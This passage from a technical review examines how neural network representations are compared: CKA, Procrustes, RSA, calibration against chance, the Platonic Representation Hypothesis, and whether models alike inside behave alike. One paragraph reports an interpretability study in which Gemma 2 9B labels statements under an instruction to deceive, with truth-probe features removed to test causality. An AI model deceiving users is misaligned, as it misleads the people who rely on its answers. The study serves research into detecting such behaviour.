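No measure was best overall, either here or across the whole benchmark. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. Procrustes was in the top half in all three areas but didn't rank first in any.

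Small differences in how the representations were prepared also affected the scores. A version of Procrustes that doesn't rescale the representations scored 0.86 at separating BERT models trained on correct and random labels, compared with 0.49 for the version in the table. The overall size of the representations evidently carried information about how the models had been trained, which rescaling removed.

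Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation for language models, and Jaccard similarity for image models. These are reasonable defaults, but the evidence comes from models trained for classification, the largest language model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests mainly used the last hidden layer. An evaluator with a specific purpose should choose a measure by its results on the test closest to that purpose, rather than by its overall ranking. In the BERT example, Jaccard similarity would have been better than CKA for finding models that rely on the same misleading clues.

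### When the inputs matter more than the measure

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have put too much effort into choosing measures and too little into choosing inputs. To test this, they needed inputs whose correct arrangement was known in advance, so they used vowels. Vowels differ largely in two resonances of the vocal tract, which standard software can measure from a recording. These two numbers place each vowel on a plane, so the distances between vowels can be calculated without using any model.

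One study tested 27 representations on recordings in 15 languages, including representations from trained speech and audio models, representations from untrained networks, and simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies (spectral features). For each representation, the study averaged the examples of each vowel and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between these averages with the acoustic distances between the vowels. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral features and 0.50 for untrained networks.

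The gap between the trained models and the spectral features depended heavily on the choice of vowels. The researchers tested this only in English, for which they had 28 vowel categories. When they drew random sets of five categories, the gaps from two sets differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 gap they were trying to measure. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the spectral features would come out ahead in about a third of such sets. The average gap changed by only 0.005 between five categories and 28.

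Five vowels give only ten distances, so some instability is unsurprising. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish each have about five vowels in the study, so sets this small do occur in practice. But when Khaous and Wisniewski compared whole rankings of representations instead of the gap, larger sets were much more stable. The table gives the correlations between pairs of rankings for English.

| What differs between the two rankings | All 27 representations | Without the 11 controls |
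| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random sets of 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Two random sets of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Two random sets of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 or more vowels, changing the measure altered the ranking more than changing the vowels did. Rankings from larger sets are stable partly because the sets overlap. Two random sets of 20 out of 28 vowels share about 14, while two sets of five usually share one or none. The study therefore supports the claim in its title for the size of a gap and for rankings based on small sets, but not for rankings in general.

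The scores also depended on how finely the researchers divided the vowels. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over untrained versions of the same network shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Grouping inputs into broad categories could therefore make weak models look better than they are.

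Most comparisons of language models use one row per text, so evaluators don't have to decide how to group inputs, but the results still depend on which texts they include. In the vowel study, excluding sounds shorter than a tenth of a second changed the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002, nearly erasing the only lead for spectral features. Khaous and Wisniewski had expected to predict the effect of such a filter from which vowels it removed most often, but the prediction failed. They recommend repeating the analysis with different cut-offs and listing every category in the comparison.

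### From one dataset to another

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether models with similar representations of one set of images also have similar representations of another. They used linear CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, which included everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They then correlated the model pairs' scores on each dataset with their scores on every other dataset.

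The correlation between model similarities on one dataset and those on another averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. Similarity on one dataset therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in similarity on another. Some models are generally more alike than others, but how a particular pair ranks may change from one dataset to another. Rankings aside, similarity was most stable for pairs of models whose average similarity was very high or very low. Datasets of everyday objects tended to give similar results, while results on the aircraft and medical images matched those on almost no other dataset.

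The kind of training had the largest influence on how well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another. They carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same picture. They carried over worst between supervised models, which learn from labelled images, and image-text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Model size made a modest difference, and architecture made little.

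The image-text models were the most similar to each other. Self-supervised models were less similar, but their degree of similarity stayed consistent across datasets. The effect of the training objective is hard to separate from that of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest collections. Ciernik and colleagues found much the same pattern with a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, so the result doesn't depend on linear CKA alone.

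Jalouzot and colleagues studied what makes language models similar. They wrote 7,700 artificial sentences that varied in 12 grammatical and lexical features, such as the type of relative clause, and measured how well each feature predicted the distances between sentences at every layer. They counted two models as similar if the same features mattered at corresponding stages. Release date and model family explained these similarities best, while size mattered less and the broad type of architecture hardly at all. Training data, methods and many other things changed together over time, so the study doesn't show which of these changes made newer models alike. Sentences built around relative clauses also test only a small part of what a language model represents, and other texts might group the same models differently.

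## Correcting representation scores for chance

Two models with nothing in common can still get a high similarity score. If each represents 1,000 inputs with 1,000 random numbers per input, linear CKA between them will be about 0.5, which looks like moderate similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trace this kind of inflation to the width of a network's layers and the number of layers. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, so their scores can rise with size even if the models are no more alike.

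### Width

The tables of inner products behind CKA include every input's inner product with itself. Random rows with many columns are nearly at right angles to each other, so these self-comparisons are much larger than the other entries. Both tables then consist mostly of the same large diagonal. For n inputs and two random representations with d columns each,

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.01 for 10 columns, 0.09 for 100, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,000. When there are far fewer columns (d) than inputs (n), it is roughly d/n.

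Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer columns. With v for the variance in each direction, the effective dimension is

e = (Σ v)² / Σ v²

A representation with a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 30 others has an effective dimension of 40²/130, or about 12. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues use an exact formula, long known to statisticians, for the average linear CKA when one model's inputs are paired with the other's at random:

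average chance CKA = √(e₁e₂) / (n − 1)

Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would average about 0.10 on 1,024 inputs.

A debiased version of CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal, which brings the chance average to zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares a random table of 1,024 rows and columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rises with the number of columns (the formula for random tables implies a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71), while the debiased version stays near zero. The debiased score is still too low on average if an evaluator records only some of a layer's neurons, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This mostly affects brain recordings, since evaluators can usually record every neuron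 in an open model.

The chance level for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on how wide the layers are. If two models' lists of k neighbours are unrelated, each input on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, where n is the total number of inputs. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

### Depth

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond. Many therefore compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This produces 144 scores for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

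Suppose the chance scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 144 scores will average about 0.15, and the highest of 2,304 about 0.17. In real networks the number of pairs matters less, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and their scores are correlated. But layers also differ in effective dimension, so searching all of them makes the evaluator more likely to find a pair with a high chance level.

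### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same analysis would produce if the two models' representations were unrelated:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairing of inputs. To report the best layer pair, calculate the scores for all layer pairs and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's tables, so that a picture of a bridge might line up with a caption about a violin. Use the same shuffle for every layer of that model.
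3. Recalculate the score in exactly the same way, including the maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on random data.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and use the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

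calibrated score = max(0, (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold))

The shuffled scores also give a p-value. If three of 200 shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, p is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.02.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers' chance scores more independent than they really are, which would tend to set the threshold too high. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the number of layers in unrelated data.

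Calibration can reverse a ranking:

| | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair of models | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17 |
| Second pair of models | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11 |

The second pair has the higher raw score, but the first pair's score is further above the scores from its own shuffled data. Calibration changes neighbour overlap much less. With a threshold of 0.012, a raw overlap of 0.135 becomes about 0.12.

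The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the evaluator needs a restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact. A score above the threshold shows only that the two models are related in some way, a standard that two models can easily meet if both have learned about the same world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

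Calibration became important because Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the world they depict corresponds to the objects.

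Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models. For each pair, they compared the picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibration on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they took the score from the best layer pair and correlated it with the language model's capability.

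| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They found no agreement beyond chance on the distances between close neighbours. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

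The weaker CKA result undermines the original evidence only to a limited extent, because that evidence rested on neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a "very weak trend" for CKA. The 204 pairs are less varied than their number suggests, since they combine 17 vision models with 12 language models from three older families.

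Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours and distances give different results. Suppose a representation is a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Two models that recognise the same attributes will tend to place the same inputs close together. But if one model gives "outdoors" more weight than the other, the distances between inputs will differ between the two models.

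They also suggest that wider models may really be more alike, because extra dimensions let a model keep its attributes from interfering with each other. So a rise in similarity with width isn't necessarily an artefact. This doesn't invalidate the shuffling, which uses the models' real representations rather than random numbers.

### Larger sets of inputs

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, so comparing them is a fairly coarse test of local structure. In a small set, a photo of a car and its caption may have the same nearest neighbour because the set contains only one other car. In a large set, the photo's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the caption's nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

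In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this with up to 15 million inputs. As the set grew, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared each input's 10 nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only the nearest one. It stayed stable when they compared the closest 1% instead. Overlap between two vision models or two language models remained between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the drop between vision and language models isn't just a result of the test becoming harder.

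An overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for 15 million inputs, so correcting for chance would barely change it. Whether it counts as convergence depends on what the hypothesis requires. Koepke and colleagues argue that a shared representation should agree at every scale. They also argue that the neighbours Gröger and colleagues called local reflect broad categories.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs from a different collection. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models, measured with 10 neighbours, fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison.

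Koepke and colleagues also found that, with a million inputs and 10 neighbours, more capable language models no longer matched DINOv2 better than less capable ones did. The trend returned when they compared the closest 1% instead of the closest 10. Even on the original 1,024 inputs, newer language models fell below the trend set by older ones when capability was measured by accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting ordinary text.

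The captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several collections of 1,024 images. The table shows the correlation between the language models' accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and their overlap with DINOv3.

| Captions | Correlation |
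| --- | --- |
| Long, detailed descriptions by people | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| Short, noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Short synthetic captions | 0.26 |

Calibration left the 0.66 unchanged, and the last figure was not statistically significant. The trend therefore continues in newer models if the captions describe the images well. But these tests again compared the closest 1%, so the objection about finer structure remains. Overlap on the best captions was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

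Better captions don't close that gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its level between two vision models, but RSA was only 51–58% of its corresponding level. In this case, the high-variance directions that dominate CKA seem to separate broad categories, while RSA also reflects the finer structure within them.

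### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* challenges the Aristotelian hypothesis by pointing out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could therefore explain the loss of the CKA trend.

To separate them, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two models' trees had in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap generally rose with model size even after calibration. They then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed:

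credit = e^(−|log(length in first model / length in second)| / τ)

Each model's distances are first rescaled to a common level. A smaller τ penalizes differences in length more. If a link's two lengths differ by 10%, its credit is about 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.39 at τ = 0.1.

| Strictness | Share of neighbour overlap that remained | Share of tree overlap that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% |
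| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| τ = 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

The rise in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. This is more informative than the lower scores themselves, which are inevitable under a stricter rule. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. Overlap among the remaining links usually exceeded chance but did not clearly increase with model size.

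### Why the studies disagree

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because the criteria differ in strength. Two models that agree on every distance also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. The reverse isn't true, as the earlier example of four inputs on a line shows. The Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest of these criteria, but the main evidence for it concerns one of the weakest.

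They also question whether calibration really showed a lack of global convergence. The threshold for a maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if the models match best at other layers. In this invented example, the chance level serves as the threshold:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest raw CKA | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chance level at the layers with that score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
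| Highest chance level at any layers | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Score calibrated at the matching layers | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Score calibrated as a maximum | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The larger model is more similar at the layers that match, but one unrelated layer with a high effective dimension makes it look less similar. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether the models are related, but it is a poor way to compare similarity across models of different sizes.

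Shi and colleagues found signs of this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated as a maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

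These results reopen the question of global convergence without settling it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed then too.

How the data were prepared mattered as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activations before scaling each representation to the same length. With both steps, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the limit on extreme activations, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Even neighbour overlap, the measure that holds up best after calibration, can therefore show opposite trends for the same models. An evaluator testing for convergence should choose the layers before seeing any scores and report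 results for more than one way of preparing the data.

### When convergence is guaranteed

Theory could show which kinds of training should lead to convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give related inputs similar representations while keeping the representations as a whole spread out. Two such networks, one for images and one for text, will learn the same representation up to a rotation under two main conditions: their training pairs must link the same states of the world, and the training objective must have only one solution apart from rotations.

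The second condition is hard to meet. If both inputs in a pair always show exactly the same state, training doesn't determine which different states belong close together, so many arrangements of the states do equally well. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), raises this problem.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters to match different texts about the same image. Its neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 inputs was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. The choice of training pairs can therefore matter more than size, at least for coarse agreement. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are the wrong kind of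 pair under the theory.

### Agreement among language models

Most of the dispute concerns vision and language models. Language models agree with each other much more, and their agreement is stronger globally than locally. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered 0.5% of the set. This may be partly because distances among close neighbours vary little, so small discrepancies strongly affect their order.

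This is compatible with the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree, while Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement grows with capability. Models of every size could agree strongly on the broad layout, while only their agreement on neighbours grows with capability.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, report strong global agreement across 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then compared the arrangement of these directions across models. Debiased CKA between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

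The same researchers fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's and applied it to the directions for words they hadn't used in the fit. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations steered it toward those words 92% as effectively as adding directions produced by the best linear map.

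## Checking whether models alike inside behave alike

Murphy and Brostow steered one model with directions taken from another to test whether a shared geometry affects what models do. Most studies of convergence measure only the geometry of the models' internal representations. A high score does not imply that two models will give the same answers or reason in the same way, nor do similar answers imply similar representations.

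### The algebra

Suppose a layer of a small network represents four inputs as the number pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the corners of a square. The next layer outputs the first number in each pair. The table shows three ways to change this network.

| Change | Inputs with the same output as before | Linear CKA with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the first number by 10 and divide the weight that reads it by 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.71 |
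| Add a third number, which is 10 if the first two match and 0 otherwise, and which the next layer ignores | 4 of 4 | 0.01 |
| Keep the representation but output the second number | 2 of 4 | 1 |

The first two changes alter the geometry without changing any output. The third preserves the geometry, but the outputs match only half the time, as expected by chance.

The first change is one case of multiplying a representation by an invertible matrix Q, which the next layer's weights can always undo. If they do, the output stays the same, but the inner product of two representations hᵢ and hⱼ becomes hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ, which generally equals the original hᵢᵀhⱼ only if Q is a rotation or reflection.

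Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Most solutions allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer, which they illustrated with an arrangement in the shape of an elephant. They then rearranged a nonlinear digit-recognition network's representations of 1,024 handwritten digits to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it predicted for any training image.

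They also found a condition under which geometry does follow from the task. Suppose small random errors affect the weights. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when activations are large, and errors in the earlier weights do more damage when the readout weights are large. If a network multiplies its activations by c and divides its readout weights by c, the expected extra error is proportional to

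c²A + B/c²

where A is the sum of the squared activations and B is the sum of the squared readout weights. Only one positive value of c minimises this. Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions most robust to such errors share a single table of inner products. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data. Training methods that keep weights small may therefore tie geometry to the task in practice, but the proof covers only two-layer linear networks.

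*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, defined as an ideal readout being able to extract the same information from both representations. This is compatible with the last row of the table, where such a readout could recover either number from either network, even though the networks output different numbers. The paper also shows that stitching has to work in both directions to establish this kind of equivalence. For example, a layer's output can always be computed from its input, but the input often can't be computed from the output.

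Nearly identical outputs are weak evidence that two models have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that turn a final representation into probabilities, as language models do. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, the final representations match up to an invertible linear map. Their CKA can still be below 1, because most such maps lower it.

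If two models' output probabilities are only nearly the same, even the linear match between their internal representations can fail. As the models grow more confident in the same answers, the probabilities of all the other options shrink toward zero. The models can then differ completely in which wrong options they place closest to the right one, with little effect on their outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch among image classifiers with similar accuracy.

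### Easy features dominate the score

Some of what a model computes barely affects a similarity score. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both correctly on new inputs, but the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

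RSA therefore rated this network as very similar to networks that computed only the easy property, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like each other, so ranking them by RSA would have paired networks that did different things.

### Decoded information and used information

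A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true, from a layer's representation. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, or later layers may ignore the information.

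*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks on probes. To find out whether a probe has only memorised words, researchers give each word a random label and retrain the probe. If it also learns the random labels well, its original success is weak evidence about what the model represents. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects, they remove the directions the probe relies on and measure whether the model's performance changes.

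In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed version of the removal test on Gemma 2 9B. The model had to label factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split one layer's activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with about two expected by chance.

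They then removed equal numbers of features from three groups and tested the model on statements that they hadn't used for the rankings:

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| High on both lists | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% |

The first group of features unsurprisingly mattered most, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. The features that only the probe weighted heavily still mattered far more than random ones. A probe's weights are therefore a rough guide to which features the model uses, and checking their accuracy requires an intervention.

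### Representations and answers in the same models

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared representations and behaviour in the same models. It used 2,539 questions that ask which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For "cat", with the options "rat" and "meow", most people chose "meow". The researchers determined each model's choice both from its representations, by checking which option lay closer to the third word, and from its written answer. They tested 32 models, 15 of them instruction-tuned. The table shows how often seven of the tuned models matched the majority of people, using each model's best layer for the representations.

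| Model | Representations | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |

Individual people matched the majority 82% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The smallest models did no better than guessing, although their representations placed the words almost as people do. The smallest and largest Qwen models look equally human in their representations, but their rates of matching the majority differ by 35 percentage points. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours the representations a little, but far too little to explain that gap. Invalid answers also explain little of it, since they made up only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers.

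### Do models that converge reason alike?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models share a way of encoding problems but not a way of solving them. They tested 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the main analysis, they used the 14 smaller models and counted a problem as hard if at most four of them solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

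| Comparison | Average linear CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Hard problems (201) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (224) | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision stage | 0.274 |
| Trained networks, all problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained networks, all problems | 0.864 |

The decision stage begins at the layer where a probe can first predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly.

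**Hard and easy problems.** Usama and Chang conclude that models' internal representations are most alike on the problems they fail. They didn't calibrate the similarity scores against chance, and with about 200 problems and layers thousands of neurons wide, the chance level could be high. If both models had an effective dimension of 100, unrelated representations would average about 0.50 on the hard problems and 0.45 on the easy ones. That difference would come only from the different number of problems in each set, and it equals most of the reported gap.

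Two other results suggest that group size doesn't fully explain the gap. In four models without instruction tuning, the hard group was larger than the easy one (173 problems against 100), which should lower its chance level. Its CKA was still higher, at 0.962 against 0.827. Neighbour overlap, whose chance level here is at most about 5%, was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584.

The hard and easy groups may contain different mixtures of benchmarks, which could still explain much of the difference in CKA. Within single benchmarks, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for truthfulness and 0.007 for commonsense, but lower by 0.122 for mathematics. These four differences average only 0.02. For the mathematics result, Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this after seeing the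 result and say it needs independent testing.

**The decision stage.** The activations used to measure the fall from 0.875 to 0.274 all come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. "After the decision" therefore means later layers, and the comparison doesn't cover any reasoning that a model writes out. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Murphy and Brostow also found strong agreement in late layers, though they compared directions for words, not representations of problems.

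**Correctness information.** A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model would answer correctly 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so the models shared little of this information to begin with. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed 1.5% of answers, or about one of at most 70, on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. It changed 5.5% of answers on a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved.

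Usama and Chang take these low figures as a sign that models encode the information without using it. But a direction could predict whether a model will be right without being one the model would use to find the answer. It might, for example, reflect how familiar the topic is. Removing random directions of the same size would also help show whether 5.5% is a small effect.

**Untrained networks.** Networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, both by CKA and by neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435), so width alone can't explain their greater similarity. The untrained networks probably group inputs by surface features such as length and format. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't correct for this, because the resemblance is real. Measuring what models have learned in common therefore requires untrained networks as a second baseline. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes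 models diverge. But training could equally replace a shared sensitivity to format with a smaller amount of shared knowledge, and the total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models' representations can be very similar on problems that most models get wrong, so similarity isn't evidence of sound reasoning. A high raw similarity score also doesn't show that models have learned the same things. The evidence is too weak to conclude that models diverge at the decision stage, or that they share information about correctness but don't use it.

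### Evidence of a link

Representational similarity can still predict behaviour on average. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open models with each other and with themselves, and had each of the resulting 276 pairs play eight games. They measured similarity separately, by running ordinary text through the models and averaging linear CKA over all pairs of layers.

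Four games rewarded cooperation. In one of them, a model gave a one-word clue and its partner had to guess the secret word. Predicted correct guesses were 66% higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar. In the other four games, the two models pooled ideas and then each wrote something, such as a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. More similar pairs produced less varied writing. The number of distinct haiku in a set of ten fell by about three from the least to the most similar pairs. The quality of the writing showed no clear trend with similarity.

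Some models are simply better at these games than others, so Potter and colleagues fitted

outcome = constant + β × CKA + effect of first model + effect of second model + noise

where β measures the link with similarity after allowing for each model's general tendencies. The link remained when they accounted for the gap between the models' scores on MMLU. It also remained when they accounted for whether the models were identical, came from the same family or shared a tokenizer, and for their difference in size.

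Similar models might score well together just because they make the same moves. After the researchers accounted for the difference between the models' choices, similarity still predicted the payoffs in two games about sharing money, but not in a number-guessing game. The number-guessing game has one equilibrium, in which both players always choose zero, so a model can play it well without anticipating anything particular about its partner.

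These results don't conflict with the algebra, which shows what is possible for some pair of networks, not what is typical of language models trained in similar ways. The link was strongest in the first third of the layers, which suggests that similar representations of word meaning matter most. But the results are correlational, and similar training data could produce both those similar representations and better guesses. The games also don't show whether similar models make the same mistakes on a benchmark, so the agreement measures are needed to test that.

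### The same geometry with different neurons

RSA and CKA compare how two networks arrange their inputs. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) object in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that two networks can match on this arrangement, and therefore on what can be decoded from them, even when the encoding is distributed differently across their neurons.

The experiment used 20 small networks trained in the usual way to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 more trained with an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups were right about 98.5% of the time. The first three rows of the table give each group's similarity to ordinary networks.

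| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
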